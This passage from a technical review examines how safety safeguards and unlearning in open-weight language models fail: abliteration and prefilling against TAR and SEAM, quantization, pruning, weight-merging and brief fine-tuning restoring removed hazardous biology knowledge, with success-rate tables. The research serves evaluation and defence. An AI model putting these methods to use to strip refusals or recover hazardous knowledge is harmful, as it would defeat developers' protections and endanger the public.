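Multiple-choice tests are also a poor way to detect refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) argues, from measurements of the refusal direction on WMDP questions, that requiring a single-letter answer already suppresses refusal. If so, refusal seldom explains a low WMDP score. The DPO model in the table is an exception, because Łucki and colleagues had trained it to refuse questions in this format. Deleting directions from that model revealed knowledge that nobody had tried to remove.

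### Safeguards built against fine-tuning

By 2026 developers had several methods meant to keep a published model safe under fine-tuning. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. SEAM arranges the weights so that fine-tuning on harmful text also wrecks the model's general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* whether an attacker needs to fine-tune such models.

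Kuo and colleagues applied both safeguards to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, using data that taught it to refuse. They then tried two attacks that involve no training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. Prefilling raised the share of harmful replies by at most nine percentage points. The other attack, abliteration, deletes a refusal direction from the weights of one layer. They tried 96 variants of it, with different layers and strengths, and counted a request as a success if any variant produced a reply that a judging model classified as harmful. They also report the success rate of a single variant chosen beforehand on other requests. The table gives success rates in percent on three collections of harmful requests.

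| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | One chosen variant | Any of 96 variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 58 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 6 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 84 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 30 | 62 or 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 8 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 40 | 33 or 77 |

The last column overstates the attack's effect, because the unattacked model had one try per request and the attacked model had 96. But an attacker who holds the weights can make 96 tries and easily tell a refusal from a compliant reply. SEAM clearly fails. TAR did better, but its true resistance is uncertain because, where the table gives two figures, Kuo and colleagues report both for what they describe as the same search. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

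These results measure how often the models comply with harmful requests. The judging model decided whether a reply was harmful, and confident but useless instructions could pass. Kuo and colleagues infer that the safeguarded models still hold harmful knowledge from their original training. That is very plausible, since the safeguards trained them to refuse, but the experiment did not measure it. The experiment does show that an attack that needs fewer resources than fine-tuning can defeat a safeguard against fine-tuning. The attacker needed about 250 example prompts from public collections. The edited weights are an ordinary model file, so one person can make the edit and share the model with people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

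### Training against the deletion

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the attack during training. At each step, the program computes a refusal direction for every layer and makes a temporary copy of the model without the direction whose removal makes harmful text most likely. It measures how well this copy predicts harmful replies, then adjusts the real model's weights so that the copy would predict them worse. A second term in the loss rewards safe replies from the model with no direction removed.

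On a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. Combined with SEAM, it lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and with TAR from 76% to 55%. Adding prefilling to abliteration raised the success rate against the model protected by ART alone to 67%. ART also made that model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

In a further experiment on the larger Llama model, ART alone reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. Combining TAR and ART gave the best balance, though abliteration still succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%. With TAR alone, abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests, compared with 26% in the first experiment, which used the same base model and request collection. TAR's effectiveness may therefore depend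 heavily on how the developer carries out the training. ART also simulates deletions at only one layer at a time, whereas Łucki and colleagues got their best result by deleting a different direction at each of several layers.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to change what the activations contain. They train a small second network to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only a layer's activations, and they reward the language model when the second network fails. If this succeeded completely, the activations at that layer would no longer separate the two kinds of text. Their attacks include Łucki and colleagues' direction removal, and they describe the method's overall robustness as competitive. But they worked on toxic language in models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer.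 A model can stop writing insults without losing any facts, so their results don't show whether the same training would remove knowledge of biology.

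## Quantization, pruning and merging of unlearned models

Many people who download a language model compress it before they run it. Quantization does this by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this rounding can bring back knowledge a model has unlearned, even if the person quantizing it isn't trying to recover that knowledge.

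### Recovery after 4-bit rounding

Zhang and colleagues used MUSE, a benchmark with two forget sets, the Harry Potter novels and a collection of BBC news articles. For each one, the makers of MUSE took a 7-billion-parameter model that had not seen the texts. They fine-tuned one copy on the forget set and the retain set together, which gave the original model, and another copy on the retain set alone. The second copy is the never-taught model that most tests of unlearning lack. (It still knows something about Harry Potter, because the retain set for the novels consists of pages from a fan encyclopedia.)

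Zhang and colleagues ran two basic methods, gradient ascent and NPO, each on its own and with one of two retain terms. The first term, labelled "prediction" in the table, is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The second, labelled "matching", penalises the model for departing from the original model's next-word probabilities on that set. They also tried RMU. The table shows the results for the novels before and after rounding to 4 bits. All scores measure word overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

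| Model | Continuing passages from the novels | Questions about the novels | Questions about the retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Never taught the novels | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, matching | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
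| NPO, prediction | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO, matching | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |
| RMU | 14.2 → 50.5 | 0.0 → 29.3 | 0.0 → 41.8 |

Zhang and colleagues report that methods with a retain term left an average of 21% of the forgotten knowledge in place, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The second figure seems to compare each model with the original after the same rounding. They give 89% for gradient ascent with matching, whose score of 75.6 after rounding is 89% of the rounded original's 85.3 but only 76% of the unrounded original's 99.8. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, report a rise from 13% to 54% on the news articles, which matches the passage scores divided by the unrounded original's. The rounded original is the better comparison for studying the mechanism,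 since rounding lowers every model's accuracy somewhat.

The never-taught model is the more important comparison for a claim of removal. Before rounding, the model unlearned by gradient ascent with matching scored below the never-taught model on both tests of the novels, so an evaluator who checked only the published file would have found no remaining knowledge of them. After rounding, the unlearned model scored 62 points above the never-taught model at continuing passages and 10.5 points above it at answering questions, where the original model's lead was 12.7 points.

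The size of the jump is less certain than the score after rounding. Zhang and colleagues give the passage score of gradient ascent with matching before rounding as 13.0 in one part of the paper and 23.8 in another, but both parts give 75.6 afterward. The RMU result is also a poor guide to how RMU behaves on biology, because this RMU model could not answer any questions about the retain set before rounding, and a careful developer would not have released it.

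Recovery varied by unlearning method on a second benchmark, which tests forgetting of facts about famous people. Scores on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 46.1 to 64.6 with gradient ascent, but only from 46.2 to 48.9 with NPO. The original model scored 85.9.

Rounding to 8 bits changed little. Two 4-bit methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding restored about as much knowledge as simple 4-bit rounding. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls quantization one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it needs no special prompts and no training on the forget set. In its tests, a model never trained on the news articles scored 2.8 points higher on questions about them after 4-bit rounding. Evaluators should therefore not count a rise of two or three points in an unlearned model as recovered knowledge.

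### Why a small edit disappears

Quantization divides the weights into blocks and rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

Q(w) = s · round(w / s), where s = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

Quantizing to N bits rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size, which is the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 2^(N-1). If the largest is 0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.8/8 = 0.1. Suppose unlearning changed a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so quantization erases the edit. At 8 bits the step is 0.8/128 = 0.00625, and the two values round to 0.3125 and 0.33125, which preserves the edit.

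Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* that an edit survives quantization only if it moves the weight across a rounding boundary. With a rounding step of 0.1, an edit of 0.02 that raises a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 is lost, because the weight stays below the boundary at 0.35 and still rounds to 0.3. The same edit raises a weight of 0.34 to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, an edit a fifth the size of the step moves about a fifth of them across. The rounded unlearned model is therefore close to the rounded original, except for a few edits that rounding has enlarged to a full step.

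Unlearning edits are small because developers want to keep the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that a popular setting for unlearning uses a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with a peak of 0.0003 when Meta first trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The retain term also holds the weights near their old values.

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their plots, the model forgets only within a narrow range of weight values, and they argue that rounding pushes it out of this range. Both explanations may be partly right, but the retain-set scores better support the idea that rounding erases the edits. Gradient ascent with matching had damaged the model's knowledge of the retain set, and rounding raised that score from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the rounded original's 50.5. Losing the edits would undo both the damage and the forgetting, whereas an arbitrary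 change to the weights seems unlikely to repair the damage.

Abitante and colleagues ran the same basic methods on MUSE, and their results look quite different. Their version of gradient ascent with matching scored 0 at continuing the novels before and after rounding, and rounding lowered its score on questions about them from 34.6 to 23.6. On the news articles, most of their models with a retain term had forgotten so little that rounding had little to restore. Abitante and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier failure, but most of their forget scores fell after rounding. How much knowledge rounding restores evidently depends on how the developer tunes the training as well as the method.

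### The cost of larger edits

A developer can make the edits large enough to survive rounding, but large edits also damage knowledge the model should keep. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold across the whole model, three of their four methods left it scoring between 0 and 1.6 on questions about the retain set. They then changed only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set, an approach they call SURE, and the three scores rose to between 46 and 50. However, one of these three models scored near zero on separate tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness.

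Wang and colleagues tried to make forgetting survive rounding with less damage. During training, their program rounds groups of weights it identifies as sensitive, so the model has to forget despite the rounding. It also keeps most layers fixed and updates only those that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. The next table compares both defences on the news articles. All the models have 4-bit weights, and the last three were trained using gradient ascent with matching.

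| Model | Continuing articles | Questions about the articles | Questions about the retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Never taught the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| No defence | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

Both defences bring the question score slightly below the never-taught model's, so rounding no longer helps an attacker on that test. SURE lowers retained knowledge by 14 points, and the newer method lowers it by 7.6. The newer method also protects less well against the two elaborate kinds of rounding, which leave the question score at 36.9 and 37.9.

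Abitante and colleagues used LoRA to concentrate the edit, training only the thin correction matrices at a much higher learning rate than is usual for unlearning. They merged the correction into the weights before rounding, so it was rounded too. On the novels, gradient ascent with matching then scored almost zero on both forget tests after rounding and 50.3 on the retain set, compared with 44.1 without LoRA. On the news articles, the same combination removed almost nothing, with a question score of 53.7 after rounding, compared with 55.1 for the rounded original model.

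The near-zero scores on the novels are not clear evidence of removal either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model that had never read the novels still scored 24.1 on the questions after rounding, so a model that scores zero may have learned to avoid the subject.

The optimiser, the algorithm that computes the weight updates, also affects how well unlearning survives 4-bit rounding. In *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), unlearning survived less well with Sophia, an optimiser that uses information about the curvature of the loss, than with simpler optimisers.

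An edit that survives rounding may still be easy to reverse by fine-tuning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance between the original and unlearned weights does not fully predict how well a model resists relearning. In its analysis, robust edits change the weights that matter for the forget set and avoid those that matter for the retain set.

### Pruning compared with fine-tuning

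Pruning compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero. A common rule scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activation it acts on, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.3 that acts on activations of about 0.1 scores 0.03. A weight of 0.05 that acts on activations of about 2 scores 0.1, so the rule deletes the larger weight first.

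Pruning can undo unlearning if the edits that hide the knowledge are in low-scoring weights. Unlike rounding, pruning doesn't move the remaining weights back toward their old values, so there is less reason to expect it to restore the original model.

Che and colleagues used this rule to delete 15% of the weights in each of 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology. The attack needed 224 runs of the model and no gradients. It succeeded and failed on similar models to the prompt attacks that also work without gradients. Fine-tuning was a much stronger attack, and in their wider comparison of eight unlearning methods, a brief round of it raised WMDP-Bio scores by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had preserved the model's general ability.

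Pruning is more useful to an evaluator as a quick predictor of other attacks. Its success correlated with that of a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from the researchers who built the unlearned models. If pruning recovers little knowledge, an evaluator has some reason to expect that prompts will also recover little, but no reason to expect the same of fine-tuning.

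An attacker can recover more knowledge by choosing more carefully which weights to delete. Łucki and colleagues did this with the RMU version of Zephyr, but their deletions still recovered less than brief fine-tuning did.

Developers can use pruning too. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) deletes the parts of a model that a particular ability depends on. Such an edit withstands rounding better than a small adjustment does. In the example above, changing a weight from 0.31 to 0 survives because the original weight would round to 0.3, while the edited weight stays at 0.

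### When the original model is public

Rounding gives an attacker an approximate copy of a model he may never have seen. If the developer has published the original, he can have it exactly. Write θ₀ for the full list of the original's weights and θᵤ for the unlearned model's. The difference between two such lists is a task vector, and the task vector for unlearning is

τ = θᵤ − θ₀

For the weight in the earlier example, τ is 0.33 − 0.31 = 0.02. Subtracting it from the unlearned model gives

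θᵤ − τ = θ₀

This subtraction restores every weight of the original model, whatever unlearning method the developer used and however large the edits were. But the attacker gains nothing from it, because he needs the original weights θ₀ to compute τ and can download and use the original model instead.

Unlearning therefore protects open weights only if the developer does it before first publishing them and withholds every earlier version that contains the knowledge. Researchers have tested much of the unlearning described so far on public models such as Zephyr and Llama, which is a reasonable way to study a method but doesn't keep the knowledge from anyone.

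Publishing both versions can also help an attacker find out what the developer removed. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) argues that the difference between an original and an unlearned model encodes information about the deleted data, and describes ways to extract some of it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes directions from the difference between two sets of weights and uses them to alter the model's activations. On the RMU version of Zephyr, this recovered 76.92% of the original's WMDP-Bio score with little effect on MMLU. That percentage overstates the recovery, because the unlearned model's near-chance score was already about 46% of the original's in Łucki and colleagues' tests.

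The choice is harder for an attacker who wants an old model's hazardous knowledge together with a new model's abilities. Suppose the developer trained θ₀ further, which added improvements g and an unlearning edit u, and published θ₀ + g + u. The attacker can compute the sum g + u but can't tell the two parts apart, so subtracting all of it only returns the old model. He can subtract a fraction λ instead:

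θ(λ) = θ₀ + (1 − λ)(g + u)

An attacker who has both the old model and the new, unlearned one can interpolate between them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. This helps him if the hazardous knowledge comes back before the new model's improvements are gone. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) studies paths between original and unlearned models and finds that forgetting does not progress evenly along them. A model halfway between the two may therefore have recovered much more or much less than half of the lost knowledge.

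### Merging with sibling models

If the developer has withheld the original, an attacker may still find siblings of the unlearned model, meaning other models trained from the same original weights. Suppose the developer had earlier published a programming model, θ₀ + c, where c is the change that taught it to program. Averaging it with the unlearned model θ₀ + u gives

½(θ₀ + u) + ½(θ₀ + c) = θ₀ + ½u + ½c

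Averaging the unlearned model with the programming model halves the unlearning edit. If the weight from the earlier example is 0.33 in the unlearned model and 0.30 in the programming model, the average is 0.315, close to the unpublished original's 0.31. Averaging the unlearned model with nine such siblings would shrink the edit to a tenth. But these siblings never went through unlearning, so they probably still have the hazardous knowledge, and the attacker could question them directly. He would need to merge only if he wanted that knowledge together with something the unlearned model does better.

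A developer can block this attack by unlearning first and training all the siblings from the unlearned model. Each sibling then has weights θ₀ + u + c, where only c differs between siblings. Any average of them contains all of u, and subtracting one from another cancels u, so the difference reveals nothing about it.

If the developer instead unlearns each sibling separately, the edits will differ. Averaging the models might then cancel part of the edits, but it might also make the forgetting more robust. The study of mode connectivity reports that combining unlearned models along the paths between them can improve resistance to relearning.

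No published work seems to test merging as an attack on an unlearned language model. Research on merging and unlearning mostly uses merging to make models forget. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes the usual approach, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting change in weights, called the task vector, from the original model. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merges two models with complementary strengths to balance forgetting against keeping useful knowledge.

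*Unmerge* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that an attack would go as neatly as the formulas suggest. It computes unlearning edits directly from existing weights, and includes a small trial on TOFU's fictional authors. In the simplest version, the directions for the forget set and the retain set overlapped almost completely, and the edit made the model worse on both together. Removing the retain-set directions first made the edit selective again. The trial used one model and one random seed, but it illustrates the general difficulty that the effects of u and c on the model's knowledge may not add up exactly, even though their weights do.

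An attacker could run into the same difficulty, with the model losing other abilities as the unlearning edit is weakened. Testing this would take little compute, because averaging needs no training and many fine-tuned versions of popular models are public.

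## Eight unlearning methods under brief fine-tuning

Unlike pruning and averaging, fine-tuning requires training, but Che and colleagues found that a few steps are enough to undo most unlearning. Their comparison of eight unlearning methods could not show whether fine-tuning had uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Distinguishing the two requires a different kind of test.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

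For each method, Che and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,600 extracts from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 extracts from Wikipedia as the retain set. They saved eight copies at even intervals during training. They also included a TAR model that the method's inventors had published, for a total of 65 models.

The eight methods included RMU and a variant, RMU+LAT, which also perturbs the activations during training in ways chosen to bring the knowledge back. RepNoise makes the activations on hazardous text resemble random noise, representation rerouting turns them at right angles to their original direction, and PB&J deletes directions that matter much more for the forget set than for other text. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term. ELM trains the model to write about the subject as someone ignorant of it would, and TAR trains it to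 withstand simulated fine-tuning.

The eleven attacks ranged from prompts to fine-tuning. Each had to work on all questions at once, so it could do little to supply the answers itself.

To compare the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues computed an unlearning score:

score = ([W(M) − W(M′)] − [G(M) − G(M′)]) / [W(M) − 0.25]

M is the original model, M′ is the unlearned one, W is accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and G is general ability. MT-Bench, which tests long written answers, makes up half of G, and MMLU and another collection of exam questions make up a quarter each. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model performs at chance on WMDP-Bio and has lost no general ability. With representation rerouting, W fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and G from about 0.65 to 0.64, so the score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96.

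The table shows the copy with the highest unlearning score for each method. All figures except that score are percentages.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 78 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 76 | 0.95 |
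| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 71 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 12 | 0.09 |

The unlearning score is a poor guide to what an attacker can recover. ELM and representation rerouting have the best scores, yet they ended at 71% and 66% after the attack, while RMU, with a lower score, ended at 57%. Representation rerouting also looks excellent when tested only with prompts, because they raised its figure by just two points, while tampering raised it by 40.

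Che and colleagues write that every fine-tuning run took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples. Even the longest run used at most about 205,000 tokens, roughly 1/1,500 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used on their models.

A single fine-tuning step on 64 extracts from biology papers in WMDP's non-hazardous collection raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Twenty-five points is about 320 questions, and 64 short extracts from harmless papers could hardly contain that many specialist answers, let alone teach them in one step. Some of the gain may come from restored test-taking habits, but the resulting scores are too high to be explained by choosing the longest option.

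### Attacks that succeed and fail together

If most attacks succeed on the same models, an evaluator can skip some of the attacks. To test how much the attacks overlap, Che and colleagues tabulated the gains from each of the 11 attacks on each of the 65 models, giving more weight to models with better unlearning scores. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that can be combined in different amounts to reproduce the table. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the attacks had been unrelated and equally variable.

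The 89% probably overstates how much the attacks have in common. The 65 models are mostly snapshots of eight training runs, so they resemble each other. The attacks whose gains vary most also dominate the analysis. The first pattern mainly separates fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks, so success with prompts is weak evidence of success with fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is more useful as an upper estimate of what prompts can do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 models, it did at least as well as the UK AI Security Institute's private attack.

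TAR seems to be the exception in resisting fine-tuning, since only one of nine runs raised its score by more than ten points. But its MT-Bench score was 12%, compared with 78% for the original model, and it often struggled to write fluent text. This damage may partly explain the resistance, but it can't be the whole explanation, because gradient difference damaged the model just as badly and fine-tuning still raised its biology score from 25% to 67%. TAR may therefore do something that gradient difference doesn't, but a model this damaged is a poor test of whether it works.

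### Telling old knowledge from new

Several of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning runs used papers from the forget set. A model that answers biology questions correctly after such a run may have recovered knowledge that unlearning left in place, or it may have just learned the material from those papers. Running the same fine-tuning on a version of Llama 3 that was never taught the biology would distinguish the two, but no such version exists.

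In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger use facts that can't be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. They make the model unlearn all the facts, then split the facts at random into sets T and V. They fine-tune the model on T and test it on V. Because T contains no information about V, a score on V well above chance must come from information that was still in the weights after unlearning.

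The idea behind the test is a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights after it. The fact is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger's example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training text had said so, the unlearned weights should look no different. Nobody can rerun history to check, so they use accuracy on V as an estimate.

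The experiments mainly used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three sets of facts it had learned in its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP on biology and cybersecurity. Removing near-duplicates and questions built on a common template cut the WMDP set from 3,260 questions to 785. Each test used 628 questions for T and 157 for V. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each tuned so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Unlearning used plain sentences and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by disrupting only one format.

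Their measure of the result is a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after fine-tuning on T)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets, but it can overstate how much knowledge came back because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% on V, for example, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Guessing alone would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. Measured from chance, the unlearned model has 36.6 of the original's 45 points, or 81%. The sets are also small, with a margin of error of up to 5.5 points on each accuracy. Even so, most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights.

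Most of the gains in the table above probably come from knowledge the model had before unlearning too, since Che and colleagues also tested gradient difference and RMU, and the two teams used versions of the same model.

### Checks on the test

Two further experiments tested whether the method can distinguish facts hidden in a model's weights from facts that are absent. In one, Deeb and Roger paired random names with random birth years and fine-tuned an ordinary Llama 3 on some of the pairs. The model never scored above 31.2% on the rest. A score a few points above chance is unsurprising, because they kept the best result from several training settings.

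They also built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays until it scored 98%, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. This left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly brought it back to 83%.

Results were different for birthdays taught by ordinary fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to that of a model that had never seen the birthdays. RMU's rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, so further training can reverse it more easily. An earlier version of their data contained a few duplicate names and showed recovery after all the methods, but the result changed when they corrected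 the data after a reviewer asked about duplicates. The finding rests on only one set of invented facts and needs repeating. If it holds, tests such as TOFU and MUSE, which first teach a model the material by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous biology that a model learned in its original training.

Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and fine-tuning on T still recovered much of V. They also tested a published RepNoise model because RepNoise is designed to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search of training settings, the fine-tuned RepNoise model scored as well as the fine-tuned original.

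A low score on V would still not prove removal. The test assumes that making the facts in T accessible also makes those in V accessible, so a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network could pass with everything still stored. The test also can't cover practical skills such as troubleshooting an experiment, because skills don't divide into independent facts. Despite these limits, researchers now use it to compare newer methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a combination that let accuracy on cybersecurity questions return only to 31.6%, compared with 54.6% for RMU.

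### Recovery from harmless text

An attacker can undo most of the unlearning without any of the forgotten material. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made Zephyr unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then fine-tuned it on paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles, none of which directly answered a test question. A judge model scored the answers to 70 WMDP questions, asked without the multiple-choice options, from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67, and the fine-tuning raised it to 5.2. With NPO, the average rose from 1 to 5.08 after fine-tuning.

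A judge model can give a wrong answer a high grade for being fluent and on topic, so these grades are weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's accuracies. With RMU, multiple-choice answers were easy to restore, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences properly. RMU's 57% in the table above may therefore overstate how much help an attacked RMU model would give in written answers.

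They explain the recovery with a toy experiment. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists. They then fine-tuned it on portions of the lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". This made the model more likely to write "Mark" next. After 17 steps of fine-tuning, it produced the pair in all 100 tests when the lists had contained seven repetitions, but it never did so when they had contained one. Unlearning had made each name less likely but left the link between them intact, so restoring the first name also restored the second.

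Fine-tuning on data unrelated to biology can also restore suppressed biology knowledge. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, took copies of Zephyr unlearned with NPO or RMU and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems or news articles. As the models improved at the new task, their WMDP-Bio scores rose. RMU had lowered the scores more at the start, but its effect faded faster. Mathematics problems don't teach virology, so this recovery is hard to explain unless the biology knowledge was still in the weights.

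One explanation is that fine-tuning restores forgotten answers when its text shares their sentence form. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made models forget the full names of some of TOFU's invented authors. They then fine-tuned one copy on other facts about the same authors, and another on questions about the full names of different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the other facts restored none of the forgotten names, while the questions about names restored them within a few steps. The forgotten answers nearly all began with the same stock phrase, and unlearning had suppressed this phrase more than the names after it. Any text that restored the phrase also restored the names.

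This contradicts *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark that attributed recovery mainly to a shared topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that its on-topic texts had received more training steps than its off-topic ones. With equal steps, most of the difference disappeared, and in a Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. As a partial remedy, they paraphrased the forget set into many forms before unlearning, and the names no longer came back. Sentence form probably explains less of the recovery on WMDP, though, because TOFU's questions are unusually uniform and biology papers have no single stock phrase to suppress.

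Xiao and colleagues give a more general explanation. They found that unlearning mainly changes the few directions along which a model's activations vary most, and that fine-tuning reverses these changes first. By their approximation, the share of the change that fine-tuning reverses along one direction after t steps is

1 − exp(−c · σ² · t)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If c·σ² is 0.5, six steps reverse 95% of the change. Along a direction where the activations spread a tenth as widely, σ² is a hundredth as large, and the same six steps reverse only 3%. Many kinds of text share the high-variance directions, so training on one kind can undo an edit aimed at another. The derivation assumes that the fine-tuning text and the forget set have the same dominant directions, which is plausible for two sets of biology papers and less so for biology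 and arithmetic. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers another theoretical account, but it covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning.

Some harmless texts work better than others in fine-tuning attacks. Che and colleagues' attack using Wikipedia succeeded and failed on much the same models as pruning and the simpler prompt attacks. Because Wikipedia was also the retain set, the unlearned models had already been trained to handle such text normally, so fine-tuning on it may have had little to repair.

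### Users who never meant to attack

Most people who fine-tune an open-weight model do so for a particular task, such as sorting customer emails or solving arithmetic problems. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some of them will unknowingly undo the developer's unlearning. Because these users would test the model only on their own task, they would not see that it could answer questions about hazardous biology again.

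If such a user publishes the fine-tuned model, an attacker can download it instead of doing the training, and so spend almost nothing. He only has to find a copy with the knowledge restored, which he can do by running a multiple-choice test on the many versions of a popular model that people have posted. A developer who estimates the cost of an attack from the price of fine-tuning would miss this route.

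A company that offers fine-tuning could refuse customers who upload biology papers, but it would have no reason to refuse those who upload arithmetic or questions that share only a sentence pattern with the forget set.

Wang and colleagues try to make unlearning withstand this kind of everyday use. They add a term to the loss:

L = L_unlearn + λ · (dℓ/dw)², evaluated at w = 1

Here ℓ is the loss on some ordinary fine-tuning task, w is a number that scales the model's output, and λ sets the weight of the term. The penalty is small when rescaling the output would hardly improve the model at that task, and it is meant to produce a model that later fine-tuning changes less. Using one task unrelated to biology in the penalty was enough to improve resistance to fine-tuning on others. Across six fine-tuning tasks, the reported robustness was on average 23% better than RMU's. That would make accidental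 recovery less common, but someone who wants the biology knowledge back can fine-tune on biology papers instead of an unrelated subject like arithmetic.

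## Training a model to resist later fine-tuning: the TAR case

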